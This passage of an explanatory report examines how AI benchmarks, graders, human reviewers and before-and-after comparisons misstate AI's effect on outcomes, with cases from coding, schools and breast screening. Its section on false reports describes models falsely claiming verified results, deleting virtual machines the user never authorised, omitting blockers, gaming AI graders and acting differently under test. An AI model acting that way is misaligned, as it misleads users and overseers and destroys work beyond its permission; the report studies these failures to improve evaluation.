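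METR also expressed the gap in terms of time horizon, which is how long a task takes a human when a model has a 50% chance of completing it. Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon was about 50 minutes when the tests judged success and 8 minutes when the maintainers did. These estimates are rough because the problems don't vary much in length, but METR considers it a robust finding that the tests greatly overstate the horizon.

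The study's main limitation is that the agents got one attempt and no feedback. A human contributor whose change is rejected can revise it in response to the reviewer's comments, and an agent could do the same. METR therefore does not claim to have found a limit on what the models can do, and suggests that better prompting might solve many of the problems with code quality. The newest model in the study dates from 2025, and current models may do better. The study also used runs from before February 2026, when the research organisation Epoch AI upgraded the software it runs the models in. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, the upgrade improved performance significantly.

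The conditions were also somewhat artificial, because the maintainers reviewed old issues without their usual automated tools and may have recognised some of the human-written changes. The gap varied from 18 points on scikit-learn to 43 on pytest. There is weak evidence that it was widening, as the maintainers' scores rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the grader's. But among models that led the field at their release, that difference was 4.1 points with a standard error of 12.1, which is no evidence of a trend.

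### When the check is too strict

A grader can also fail correct work. In February 2026 OpenAI reported an audit of 138 of the 500 problems, chosen because its o3 model did not solve them consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in 59.4 per cent of the 138. Most of the flaws were tests that required a particular way of writing the code or checked for features the description never mentioned. In one problem, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that does not appear in the description, so a model that fixes the fault with a differently named function fails.

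This matters for METR's result because METR assumed that maintainers would reject every change that failed the tests. METR checked 31 such changes, covering 27 problems, and found only one problem on which the tests had rejected a valid change. But OpenAI's audit implies that at least 82 of the 500 problems, about 16 per cent, have serious flaws. If maintainers would accept some of the changes that failed, the true gap is smaller than 24 points. The finding that maintainers reject many of the changes that *pass* does not depend on METR's assumption.

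OpenAI audited only problems that a strong model often failed, so its engineers were likely to find tests that were too strict and unlikely to find tests that were too lenient. A company that investigates only the runs its checker rejected will likewise miss bad runs that the checker accepted, and will conclude that its pipeline is better than the dashboard shows.

The models had also seen some of the answers. All the models OpenAI tested could reproduce original fixes or exact wording from some problem descriptions, presumably because the public code was in their training data. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and recommended a harder one, SWE-Bench Pro.

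OpenAI later withdrew that recommendation. Leading models' scores on the new benchmark's 731 public problems had risen from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent in eight months, and OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30 per cent of the problems are broken. Some have overly strict tests, and others have tests so thin that an incomplete fix passes. These two kinds of error may partly cancel out in a single score, so even a roughly accurate total can credit the wrong runs.

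### The agent that did nothing

The simplest way to test a checker is to submit no work to it. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, did this with τ-bench, which tests customer service agents for an airline and a shop. Some of its tasks are deliberately impossible, such as changing a ticket that cannot be changed under the airline's rules. The correct response is to refuse and leave the booking alone. An agent that returned empty responses also left the booking alone, so it passed those tasks. It scored 6 per cent on the retail tasks and 38 per cent on the airline tasks, where an agent built on GPT-4o, a leading model of 2024, scored 35 per cent.

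The GPT-4o agent may still have been useful, because it presumably completed some tasks that required a change and failed some that required none. But a buyer can learn very little from a score of 35 per cent on a test where an agent that does nothing scores 38 per cent. The same thing can happen in a company. If 38 per cent of refund requests are ineligible, a pipeline that never refunds anyone will leave the right balance in 38 per cent of accounts.

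Zhu and colleagues examined ten widely used benchmarks for agents. In seven, a passing result did not reliably mean that the agent had completed the task. Seven of the ten had faults in the tasks themselves, such as shortcuts or impossible requirements. An agent could score 100 per cent on SWE-Lancer, a set of freelance programming jobs, without completing any of them. KernelBench, which tests agents on writing fast programs for graphics chips, overstated the share of correct programs by 31 percentage points because its test inputs covered too few cases. WebArena, which tests agents on websites, overstated performance by 5.2 per cent because of faults in its text matching.

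Benchmark developers and users have acted on some of these problems. Zhu and colleagues applied their checklist to CVE-Bench, a cybersecurity benchmark, and reduced its overestimation of agents' performance by 33 percentage points, a result security experts confirmed. Epoch AI now labels SWE-bench Verified "Flawed". It also blocks internet access and deletes each project's later history before a run, so that an agent cannot look up the human solution. These fixes don't correct old leaderboard scores, so a buyer comparing products needs to know which version of a benchmark each vendor used.

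Newer benchmarks come closer to testing the outcome. In *$\tau^\tau$-Bench*, Shi, Dhandhania and colleagues (2026) had coding agents build an entire customer service agent from a company's records, its existing code and a client who could answer questions, then graded the result by having simulated customers use it. A version built by experts scored 82.2 per cent. The coding agents asked the client almost nothing, searched the records superficially and delivered the first design that ran. A pipeline that works this way can pass a check for working software without anyone having found out what the client needed.

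### False reports from current models

Models sometimes falsely report that they have finished a task, even when the software has no fault. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes how GPT-5.6 Sol edited a research draft to say it had computed and verified an equation when it had not. The script behind the claim assigned the known answer, so comparing its output with the expected value would have shown an exact match.

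In another case, a user authorised Sol to delete three remote virtual machines. When Sol could not find them, it chose three others without asking, shut down their active processes and removed working files. It later acknowledged that unsaved work might have been lost, and it stopped when the user objected. A check that counted the machines Sol acted on, without comparing their names with the user's list, would have passed because the count was three, as expected.

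*Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, published by OpenAI in November 2026, reported that both models performed about as well as their predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, on most alignment tests (tests of whether a model behaves as its developers intend). They took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks. In two tests, however, they failed more often than GPT-6 Astra to mention an obstacle that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. The *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) lists these omissions under "Blocker Deception". Extra instructions in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, substantially reduced them.

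That last result is encouraging for companies because it suggests that part of the remedy is easy to implement. A pipeline can require every report to list what the agent could not find, could not open or did not try. But the agent still writes the list, so it may leave something out. If the missing file was a spreadsheet of overdue invoices, a separate program can check whether the agent ever opened it.

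*GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) argues that the steady scores mean the situation has worsened, because tests become more misleading as models improve. Models can often tell when they are being tested, so their behaviour in a test may differ from their behaviour in deployment.

However, *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 6 December 2026) relays a report that the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. This is compatible with OpenAI's finding, because a model that no longer games its tests can still fail to mention a missing file in its summary. Better models also won't fix a swallowed exception in the surrounding software unless someone asks them to look for it.

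### When one model grades another

Many pipelines use a second model as the checker because it is cheap and can read free text. The checker helps less if it makes the same mistakes as the first model.

In the earlier example, 40 of 100 runs failed. If two checkers each catch 80 per cent of those failures and their misses are independent, both miss 4 per cent, so 1.6 bad runs get through and under 3 per cent of reported successes are false. If they miss exactly the same runs, the second checker adds nothing, and 8 bad runs get through, as with one checker. If the second catches half of what the first missed, 4 get through and about 6 per cent of reported successes are false. The second checker's value therefore depends on its catch rate on the failures the first one missed, which can't be worked out from its overall catch rate of 80 per cent.

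An agent and its grader can make the same error for several reasons. Two copies of a model, or two models with similar training data, may misread an ambiguous request in the same way. A grader may also accept an answer because it would have written the same one. Even a completely different model will be misled if it reads the same false record. For example, if the log wrongly shows that a refund went out, a grader that sees only the log has good reason to accept it.

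Changing the evidence a checker uses can therefore help more than changing its model. A ten-line program that looks up the payment record can't interpret language, but it doesn't share the agent's mistakes about whether the money moved. It can't judge whether the customer was entitled to the refund, but a model that reads the rules and the original request can. Together, the program and the model cover more than two models reading the same transcript would.

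A fixed catch rate also assumes that nobody is optimising against the checker. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, remarks that Astra seems very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly, which may differ from what the user wanted. This is one commentator's impression, but it is what we would expect from Goodhart's law if a model was rewarded for high grades in training.

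OpenAI's audit of SWE-Bench Pro offers a rare comparison of model and human reviewers on the same material. Both looked for benchmark problems whose tests were too thin, a fault that lets bad work pass. This was the fault human engineers named most often in 9.4 per cent of the benchmark (about 69 problems). The review by AI agents, with a researcher making the final judgement, found it in only 4.1 per cent (about 30). The AI-led review was still useful. It flagged 200 broken problems in all, compared with the engineers' 249, and OpenAI points out that models now make it practical to inspect benchmarks at a depth that used to be too expensive.

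### Human sign-off

Companies often put a person at the end of a pipeline to approve its work. Whether this helps depends on what the person can see and how long they have. Someone who approves 200 refunds in an eight-hour day has 2.4 minutes for each. If they see only the agent's summary, they cannot notice an obstacle that the summary omits, however careful they are.

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green made a general case against relying on such reviewers. Green surveyed 41 policies that call for human oversight and argued that people are mostly unable to do what the policies expect. People defer to wrong advice, override correct advice, and struggle to judge when an algorithm is reliable. The policies can make matters worse by giving agencies a reason to adopt flawed systems and someone to blame when those systems fail. Green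 proposes requiring agencies to show evidence that their form of oversight works before submitting their case to public review.

Later writers accept much of this diagnosis but think oversight can work under the right conditions. Sterz and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, argue that an overseer needs the power to change the result, access to the relevant facts, self-control and suitable intentions. Laux (2023), in *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence*, proposes designing institutions on the assumption that overseers may fail, for example through collective decisions and limited terms for overseers.

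METR's maintainers meet most of these conditions, and they found faults the tests had missed. They knew the projects, read the code instead of a description of it, and could reject a change without losing anything. METR paid them by the hour, with a bonus if their peers rated their reviews highly. The doctors who reviewed the health algorithm's referrals had far less effect on the racial gap, perhaps because nothing they saw showed that the score measured cost. Both cases fit Green's demand for evidence better than they fit a general verdict on human review.

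A company can measure its reviewers by slipping known failures into their queue. Suppose it plants 50 failed runs and a reviewer catches 10, a catch rate of 20 per cent (the true rate is plausibly between 11 and 33). If that reviewer checked the runs approved by the weak checker, which let through 28 bad runs in every 100, the false share of reported successes would fall from 32 to 27 per cent. If the reviewer could open the payment record and caught 90 per cent, the false share would fall to about 4 per cent. The planted runs should include omitted obstacles and unverified writes as well as obvious mistakes, and the company has to remove them before any money moves. It still needs to audit approved runs at random, because it can't plant kinds of failure it hasn't thought of.

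## Why can the AI do its step well while the outcome stays the same?

An AI component can do its step correctly and still leave the outcome unchanged when another step limits the whole process, when nobody acts on what the AI produces, or when saving one person time creates work for someone else. These cases differ from that of an agent that falsely reports a finished job, which has failed at its own step.

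### Amdahl's law

Gene Amdahl, a computer designer, argued in 1967 that making one part of a computation faster helps only in proportion to the time that part takes. The same is true of any process whose steps follow one another. Let the process take one unit of time, and let AI make a share p of it s times as fast while the rest stays as it was. The new total time T and the overall speed-up are

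$$T = (1-p) + \frac{p}{s}, \qquad \text{speed-up} = \frac{1}{T} = \frac{1}{(1-p)+p/s}$$

Suppose a software feature takes 100 days from request to release, and coding takes 25 of them. If AI doubles the speed of coding, the feature takes 87.5 days, which is only 12.5 per cent less. Even if coding took no time, the feature would still take 75 days.

The law assumes that the other steps stay the same, but faster coding can slow them down. Another engineer usually reviews code before it goes into a product, and AI may give that engineer more to read. If review took 20 days and grows by half, most of the gain disappears:

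| Days | Before | Coding twice as fast | Review also grows by half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 25 | 12.5 | 12.5 |
| Review | 20 | 20 | 30 |
| Everything else | 55 | 55 | 55 |
| Total | 100 | 87.5 | 97.5 |

The net fall is 2.5 per cent. If review grew by 62.5 per cent instead of 50, there would be no gain at all.

A share of 25 per cent for coding may be too high. In *EngThrive*, an account of how Microsoft measures its engineers' productivity, Houck, Bozarth and colleagues (2026) put writing new code at about 15 per cent of a developer's day, or 25 to 30 per cent with testing and debugging. They warn against extrapolating from a well-known finding that AI cut the time for certain coding tasks by up to 56 per cent. Even if AI saved that much time on all new code, it would save 8.4 per cent of the day. Features also spend days waiting for a decision or a release slot, so coding probably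 makes up an even smaller share of delivery time.

Amdahl's law describes the time for one feature, but a team handling a stream of features can do worse. Suppose developers submit ten changes a day and reviewers can approve ten. If AI doubles the submissions but reviewers keep the same pace, the team still releases ten changes a day and the queue grows by ten. After 20 working days, 200 changes are waiting, and a new one waits 20 days for review. The dashboard shows twice as much code, while customers get the same number of changes as before and wait longer for each one.

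The limit holds only if the way of working stays the same. An agent that also tests and reviews speeds up more of the process, which raises p. A team might also drop a step, for example by building a rough version in an afternoon instead of debating a specification for two weeks.

### Code output and delivery in 2025 and 2026

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) measures the extent to which faster coding carries through to finished software. It covers more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. Many developers with no recorded AI tool may have been using one privately, so the researchers matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with someone who had been similarly active in the same week a year earlier.

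After adopting agents that write code alongside them, developers produced 741 per cent more lines of code. They opened 65 per cent more pull requests, which are proposed changes that somebody reviews before they enter the product, and published 20 per cent more releases. Autocomplete, an older tool that suggests code as the developer types, raised lines of code by 228 per cent and releases by 10 per cent.

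Demirer and colleagues explain the pattern with a model in which each stage combines the output of the previous stage with human effort. Its key number is the *elasticity of substitution*, which measures how easily more of one can make up for a lack of the other. At zero they combine only in fixed proportions, like cars and steering wheels. The researchers estimate 0.25. To see what this implies, take a single stage that puts equal weight on code X and human effort H (the equal weights are an assumption for illustration):

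$$Y = \left(\tfrac{1}{2}X^{-3} + \tfrac{1}{2}H^{-3}\right)^{-1/3}$$

The exponent −3 is (0.25 − 1)/0.25, where 0.25 is the elasticity. If X and H both start at 1, so does the stage's output Y. Doubling the code then raises output by 21 per cent, but even unlimited code raises it by only 26 per cent, because human effort stays the same.

Releases are an imperfect measure of finished work, since each one may now contain more. The researchers therefore also looked at four large marketplaces for apps and other software. Since mid-2025, the number of new apps has risen in all four, though only slightly in one. Total use of new apps in their first three months has not risen in any of them. The extra apps may be poor, or people may need longer to find them, and these data aren't enough to tell which explanation is right. The data also exclude software that companies build for internal use, which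 employers can require people to use.

Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, looked inside companies, using records from an engineering analytics platform called Jellyfish. They compared firms before and after they adopted AI, taking advantage of the fact that firms adopted it at different times. Woodruff (2026), in *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News*, summarises the November version, which covers 655 firms and about 720,000 engineers. After a firm adopted agents:

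| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | +44% |
| Pull requests | +35.7% |
| Time from pull request to approval | +56.1% |
| Comments per change | +38.6% |
| Tasks that teams marked as resolved | +13.7% |

The rise in approval time is close to the invented 50 per cent in the worked example, where a rise of 56 per cent would leave a net saving of 1.3 per cent. The increase in resolved tasks is borderline statistically significant, and the earlier generation of AI assistants had essentially no effect on the number of tasks resolved. Adding reviewers may be hard, because people who already knew the code did 83 per cent of reviews.

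*State of AI-assisted Software Development* (2025), a survey report from DORA, Google's research programme on software delivery, found a similar result. AI adoption was associated with higher delivery throughput, a change from the year before, but also with less stable delivery. DORA's lead, Nathen Harvey, told TechTarget, "It's not a huge improvement, but it is decidedly an improvement."

Vendors' figures are starker. Faros AI's *Key Takeaways from the DORA Report 2025* reports 98 per cent more merged pull requests while organisations' delivery stayed flat. That result comes from Faros AI's own telemetry, not from DORA's research. *Your AI software factory has an inventory problem* (Confident Commit, 2026), a newsletter from the software-testing company CircleCI, found that most teams were not shipping faster in August 2026, although builds were failing less often than at the start of the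 year. Both companies sell products for managing software delivery, so they have a commercial interest in reporting a bottleneck there.

The academic studies suggest that finished work does increase, though by less than the amount of code. If the estimate of 13.7 per cent more finished work is right, the gain is real, and a deployment that achieves it is not an illusory solution. But a manager who reports the 44 per cent rise in code as the benefit overstates the gain about threefold.

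The best remedy for a bottleneck may not involve AI. In late 2025, Microsoft's CoreAI organisation, which has thousands of developers, set out to cut meetings and protect time for focused work. Houck and colleagues report that pull requests rose by 13 per cent within eight weeks, about four times as much as in a comparison group.

### Wisconsin's dropout warnings

Between 2012 and 2023, Wisconsin's Department of Public Instruction ran a system that predicted which pupils would not finish high school on time. It used conventional prediction methods, not language models, and drew on over 40 facts about each pupil, such as test scores, attendance and family income. Schools received a score for each pupil and a label of low, moderate or high risk. Perdomo, Britton and colleagues (2023) checked the predictions for about 215,000 pupils against what happened to them in *Difficult Lessons on Social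 Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools*.

The system did its step well, which was to predict who would graduate on time. About 97 per cent of the pupils it labelled low risk did so, compared with 83 per cent of those at moderate risk and under 70 per cent of those at high risk. Its AUC was 0.80 (0.5 is no better than chance). The ranking was less fair between groups. Among pupils with an actual graduation rate of 80 per cent, the system gave White pupils around a 35 per cent chance of graduating and non-White pupils closer to 60 per cent, so a school that worked down the list would have reached the White pupils first.

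To find out whether the labels helped anyone graduate, the researchers used a *regression discontinuity*, which compares people just on either side of a cut-off. The system labelled pupils high risk if their predicted chance of graduating was below roughly 75.5 per cent. A pupil at 75.4 per cent and one at 75.6 are practically identical, but the first was labelled high risk and the second moderate risk. If schools gave extra help to pupils labelled high risk and it worked, those just below the cut-off should graduate at a higher rate than those just above it.

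Across 1,888 pupils close to the line, the estimated jump was 4.8 percentage points, with a 95 per cent range from −2 to +11.6. For the line between low and moderate risk, the estimate was 2.2 points, with a range that also included zero. An effect of 4.8 points would be large, about the difference between a school at the 35th percentile for graduation and one at the 85th, according to Perdomo and colleagues. If it applied to every high-risk pupil, about 340 more a year would graduate on time, but the range runs from 140 fewer to 830 more. A study would need about four times as many pupils near the line to have a good chance of detecting an effect of this size.

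So the study does not show that the warnings failed. It also measures only the effect of the label. If counsellors ignored the labels and helped everyone with a worrying score, outcomes would not jump at the cut-off, even if the system did a lot of good.

It is unclear what schools did with the warnings. About two-thirds of districts logged in at least once a year, and the analysis covered only those, so unopened reports don't explain the weak result. The state recommended starting with high-risk pupils but did not require it. According to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025), the state gave schools no prescriptive guidelines for acting on the scores, and nobody systematically recorded what help pupils received. Some schools may have done nothing, and others may have tried tutoring that didn't work. These problems need different remedies, but after more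 than a decade of scores the state had no records to show which had occurred.

Perdomo and colleagues describe an earlier randomised trial that offers similar evidence. The US Department of Education assigned about half of 73 schools to adopt a warning system. After a year, those schools had slightly less chronic absence, but the system had no effect on suspensions or low grades, and staff found it hard to put into practice.

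### Would school-level information have been enough?

Perdomo and colleagues then asked whether Wisconsin needed individual scores. They trained one model on all the data and another only on facts about schools and districts, such as size, budget and local income. They tested both on about 40,000 pupils and took the 11 per cent each model ranked most at risk, the same share the state labelled high risk.

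| | All information | School and district only |
|---|---|---|
| Pupils in the group who graduated on time | 61% | 68% |
| Attendance | 88% | 91% |
| Test scores, in standard deviations below average | about 1.1 | about 0.7 |

The individual model is better at finding future dropouts, but the researchers argue that this makes no difference to how many pupils graduate. If help raises any struggling pupil's chance of graduating by 5 percentage points, it adds about 5 graduates for every 100 pupils helped, whether 61 or 68 per cent of them would have graduated anyway. A list of schools is also cheaper to produce, and the state can respond to it with measures that don't work for single pupils, such as smaller classes. Perdomo told The Markup (2023) that this approach was "much more actionable".

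The argument depends on help raising every pupil's chance of graduating by the same 5 points. If help instead led one in eight would-be dropouts to graduate, it would raise graduation by 4.9 points in the first group and 4 points in the second, and the individual scores would be useful. Or pupils with better attendance and test scores may respond more to help, in which case the school-level list would do better. Nobody knows which is true, because the help wasn't recorded.

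School-level targeting also misses struggling pupils in good schools. For about 10 per cent of pupils, the individual model predicted a less than 90 per cent chance of graduating, yet they were not on the school-level list. Perdomo and colleagues reply that those schools have more staff time for each struggling pupil. They also caution against applying their result to places that are very different socially and geographically, such as New York City.

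Five of Wisconsin's more than 500 high schools account for 10 per cent of its dropouts, and officials could find those schools without a model. The researchers conclude that the bottleneck is finding and paying for help that works. In terms of Amdahl's law, the state had improved a step that was already nearly good enough.

### Work that moves to someone else

*Workslop* is AI-written work that looks finished, but the recipient has to correct or decipher it. Suppose a consultant uses AI to write a report in one hour instead of three, and four colleagues then spend 45 minutes each working out what it means. The consultant truthfully reports saving two hours, but the colleagues spent three hours on the report, so the company lost an hour overall.

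Much of the evidence on correction time comes from surveys. InfoQ's *Developers Reporting Double-Digit Weekly Time Savings From AI Fell* (2026) covers one by Atlassian, which sells software for managing development teams. The share of developers who said AI saved them ten or more hours a week fell from 68 to 26 per cent in a year, and only 28 per cent reported noticeably less friction than before AI. Engineering leaders said they spent more time than developers did managing and correcting AI output. Hale (2026), in *Workers are spending hours every week 'botsitting'*, describes a similar complaint among workers in general, who deliver faster with AI but then have to review its work.

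These surveys are good evidence that people find correcting AI tiresome, but weak evidence of how much time it takes. The drop from 68 to 26 per cent is too large to take at face value, given that the tools were improving. Developers may have become more realistic, or may no longer remember how long things took without AI. People sent bad memos before AI, and recipients can't always tell whether AI wrote one, so counting bad memos doesn't show how many AI added. Atlassian also has a commercial interest, because its customers are more likely to buy coordination tools if AI alone doesn't remove the friction.

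Work records are stronger evidence. Chen and Stratton estimate, in the version Woodruff describes, that adopting agents reduced coding labour by 22.7 per cent and raised review labour by 43.4 per cent. At those rates, a firm's total hours on the two tasks fall if its engineers previously spent more than about 1.9 hours coding for every hour of review, and otherwise they rise.

Reviewers at these firms took longer and commented more, though Woodruff had expected them to approve AI code without careful review. Bug reports did not change significantly, so the longer reviews may have kept bad code out of the product. Woodruff adds that companies that pay for engineering analytics are probably more disciplined than most.

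In June 2025 the technology chief of a mid-sized software firm announced a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 of the firm's developers and nearly 200,000 pull requests. It compared each developer's output before and after starting to use AI with that of colleagues whose use had not changed. Output rose by about 12 per cent when a developer started using AI, about the same gain as Microsoft's CoreAI achieved by cutting meetings, and then kept growing with use. The firm neared its target in April 2026, ten months after announcing it.

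The additional pull requests were larger and contained proportionally more new features and bug fixes, so the gain did not come from developers splitting their work into smaller pieces. Working longer accounted for at most a fifth of it. But each reviewer's load doubled. Within months, automated review covered more changes than human review, and the people who still reviewed code increasingly approved it without comment.

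The firm's chosen metric measured the extra output but none of this. It is uncertain whether any harm was done. Engineers undid changes or fixed them after merging about as often as before, which is encouraging, and automated review may have been good enough. But reviewers also learn how the code works by reading it, and a loss of that knowledge might not show up until someone has to repair an unfamiliar system in a hurry. He and colleagues describe the firm as an unusually favourable case, with unlimited access to AI tools, so gains at other companies are likely to be smaller.

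The ten months also show the risk of the opposite error, which is giving up on a deployment too early. DevOps Paradox's *What the DORA AI ROI Report Really Says* (2026) reports DORA's finding that productivity dips in the first one to three months before it climbs. A review after one quarter could have rejected this deployment, which later nearly doubled output.

### Breast screening in Sweden

In most European screening programmes, two radiologists read every mammogram. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that randomly assigned about 106,000 Swedish women to this standard method or to AI-supported screening. The AI sent low-risk mammograms to one radiologist and high-risk ones to two, and it marked suspicious areas for them. Interim results had shown that AI cut the radiologists'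 reading workload by 44 per cent.

Finding more cancers is a proxy for the real purpose of screening, because some tumours grow so slowly that they would never have caused harm. The researchers therefore chose as their main measure *interval cancers*, which doctors diagnose between screenings, or within two years of the last one. These are often more aggressive, and an increase would have meant that the AI was missing dangerous tumours. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) gives the counts:

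| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Share of all these cancers found at screening (sensitivity) | 80.5% | 73.8% |

Healthy women got the all-clear equally often in both groups. Interval cancers were 12 per cent less common with AI, but the estimate ranges from 35 per cent fewer to 18 per cent more, so the reduction could be due to chance. The trial aimed to rule out an increase of 20 per cent or more, and it did. A trial would need over half a million women in each group to confirm a 12 per cent reduction.

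The rise in sensitivity is less informative than it looks, because finding more cancers at screening raises the figure even if the number of interval cancers stays the same. Had interval cancers stayed at 93 while screening found 338 cancers, sensitivity would have been 78.4 per cent, so about two-thirds of the rise comes from additional detection alone. Screening with AI found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, while interval cancers fell by only 0.2 per 1,000. Most of the additional tumours would not have been diagnosed within two years without AI. Some of the women will benefit from earlier treatment, and others may have had treatment they did not need. Later screening rounds should help to show the balance between this benefit and harm.

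The best-supported result is therefore that radiologists did far less reading and women were not substantially worse off, with good signs that some were better off. This is a real gain for a health service that is short of radiologists.

The Swedish screening programme was short of reading time, and the AI directly reduced how much it needed. Wisconsin's schools were short of effective help for pupils, which a risk score doesn't supply. The Swedish AI's risk score also led to a definite action, because it determined how many radiologists read the image, and the programme already had a procedure for following up suspicious findings. With the early sepsis alerts, by contrast, doctors had often already acted. The Swedish researchers also counted the reading work of all the radiologists, so the saving could not have come from shifting work from one reader to another.

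### Incident response at Microsoft

Microsoft has weaker evidence from a similar kind of deployment. One of its engineering organisations, with 3,000 developers, adopted Azure SRE Agent, a Microsoft tool that helps engineers deal with faults in running services. Houck and colleagues report that the organisation's incident mitigation time, from detecting a fault to bringing its effects under control, improved 2.4 times as fast as it did across the company as a whole.

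They acknowledge that this was not a controlled experiment. They don't give the underlying times, and 2.4 times a small improvement may still be small. The organisation had set out to reduce the burden of incidents and may have made other changes too. Average mitigation time also falls if a team starts logging more trivial faults. Microsoft sells the tool, whereas Swedish public funds and cancer charities paid for the mammography trial.

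Mitigation time is still a good measure. It includes every step between detecting a fault and controlling it, such as diagnosis, approval and repair, so speeding up one step improves it only if the whole process gets shorter. If the agent had written incident summaries faster but engineers had waited just as long for permission to restart a server, mitigation time would hardly have changed.

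## Would the result have improved without the AI?

Engineers across Microsoft were getting incidents under control faster, so the organisation that adopted the SRE agent would probably have improved somewhat without it. If it improved 2.4 times as fast as the company, about 42 per cent of its improvement matched the company-wide trend. The other 58 per cent is a rough estimate of the agent's effect, provided that nothing else set that organisation apart. Nobody can observe what would have happened without an AI, so every estimate of its effect depends on a substitute such as this company-wide trend.

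### Why before-and-after comparisons mislead

People most often use the period before the AI arrived to estimate what would have happened without it. This works only if nothing else would have changed, but companies tend to buy AI when other things would have changed anyway.

Organisations often buy an AI system after an unusually bad period. Suppose a helpline's average wait varies randomly from month to month around 10 minutes, with a standard deviation of 2 minutes. The worst month in a year will typically be about 13.3 minutes. If managers then install a bot, they can expect the wait to fall by about 25 per cent, to 10 minutes, the next month even if the bot does nothing. This effect is called regression to the mean. Comparing the result with the whole previous year, instead of the month that prompted the purchase, removes most of it.

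Demand is also seasonal. A shop that gets 50,000 enquiries every December and 35,000 every February will see a 30 per cent drop after launching a bot in January, even if the bot has no effect. If it launches the bot in October, the rise in enquiries before Christmas will hide any reduction the bot achieves.

An improvement may come from other changes made at the same time as the AI deployment. If a company installs a bot in the same month that it simplifies its refund form, complaints may fall because fewer customers make mistakes on the form. Managers often launch such changes together on purpose, and then nobody can tell how much each one contributed.

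Finally, keen or able staff adopt first, so simply comparing users with non-users can overstate a tool's effect. Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva (2026), in *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents*, studied which Microsoft engineers tried Copilot CLI, a command-line coding agent. The odds of trying it in a given week were 34 per cent higher for engineers who had been creating at least two pull requests a week than for those who had created none. Users would therefore tend to produce more code than non-users even if the tool had no effect. The odds were also 216 per cent higher for engineers when more than a quarter of the colleagues under the same senior manager already used it, which would raise a 2 per cent chance of trying it in a given week to about 6 per cent. Comparing each engineer's output before and after adoption removes fixed differences between engineers, but people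 may also try a coding agent just when they start a project with a lot of coding, when their output would rise anyway.

### A difference-in-differences example

A *difference-in-differences* estimate compares the change in a group that gets the AI with the change in a group that does not. Suppose two support teams each average 600 seconds per case, and one gets an AI assistant.

| Average handling time | Before | After | Change |
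|---|---|---|---|
| Team with AI | 600 s | 510 s | −90 s |
| Team without AI | 600 s | 546 s | −54 s |

$$\text{effect} = (510 - 600) - (546 - 600) = -90 + 54 = -36 \text{ seconds}$$

The AI saves an estimated 36 seconds, but a manager who looked only at the AI team would claim 90. The other 54 seconds might come from easier cases or a faster computer system, and we don't need to know which to use the method.

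It does require *parallel trends*, the assumption that without the AI, both teams' averages would have changed by the same amount. *Does the AI Productivity Dividend Diminish?* (2026) needs a version of this assumption to compare firms whose payrolls were more exposed to generative AI before ChatGPT appeared with firms whose payrolls were less exposed. The two main threats it names are that the more exposed firms may already have been improving faster, and that something else may have affected them at the same time, such as a change in demand for digital services after the pandemic.

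Either problem could make the estimate of 36 seconds wrong. If the AI team was already speeding up and would have saved 80 seconds a case anyway, the assistant saved only 10. If the team would have saved 100, the assistant added 10 seconds to each case. The estimate could also be too low, for example if the AI team took on a difficult new product halfway through.

The two teams need not start at the same level, but if they don't, the estimated effect depends on whether their changes are compared in seconds or in percentages. Suppose the comparison team had started at 300 seconds and fallen by 9 per cent, to 273. Subtracting the changes in seconds gives an effect of 63 seconds (90 − 27). If the AI team would also have improved by 9 per cent without the AI, it would have reached 546 seconds, and the effect is 36 seconds again. Both calculations are correct, but they rest on different assumptions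 about how much the AI team would have improved without the AI.

Data from before the launch can help, since teams whose results moved together for two years are more likely to have continued doing so without the AI. The data also show how much the gap between the teams varies by chance. If it often changes by 30 seconds in a quarter with no AI involved, a result of 36 seconds is weak evidence that the AI made a difference.

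Murphy-Hill and colleagues used a refined version of this method. They compared engineers who started using Copilot CLI or Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in one week of January 2026 with engineers who never used either. They used 461 days of earlier data to estimate how the adopters' output usually followed that of the others, then projected what the adopters would have produced without the tools over the next 115 days. The adopters merged 24 per cent more pull requests than projected (range 14.5 to 33.7 per cent).

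To check the method, the researchers reran it as if the rollout had happened on 6 October 2025, when there was no effect to find. This placebo test gave a reassuring −1.1 per cent, but its range ran from −10.6 to +8.6, so a bias large enough to account for a third of the 24 per cent could have gone undetected. The test also cannot rule out the influence of events in January that affected only the adopters, such as a product deadline.

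The researchers also compared each engineer's weeks with one another. Engineers merged 15 per cent more in weeks when they used an agent on three days than in weeks when they did not use one, and 50 per cent more when they used one on five or more days. Much of that difference may reflect how people spend their weeks, since an engineer who spends most of the week in meetings will neither use the tool nor merge much code. Murphy-Hill and colleagues treat it as an association, not a cause. They also note that they work for Microsoft, which sells AI tools and owns the maker of Copilot CLI. The 24 per cent figure is still fairly good evidence that output rose, but it measures the gain over older AI tools that Microsoft's engineers already had, not the whole benefit of AI.

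### METR's 2025 experiment

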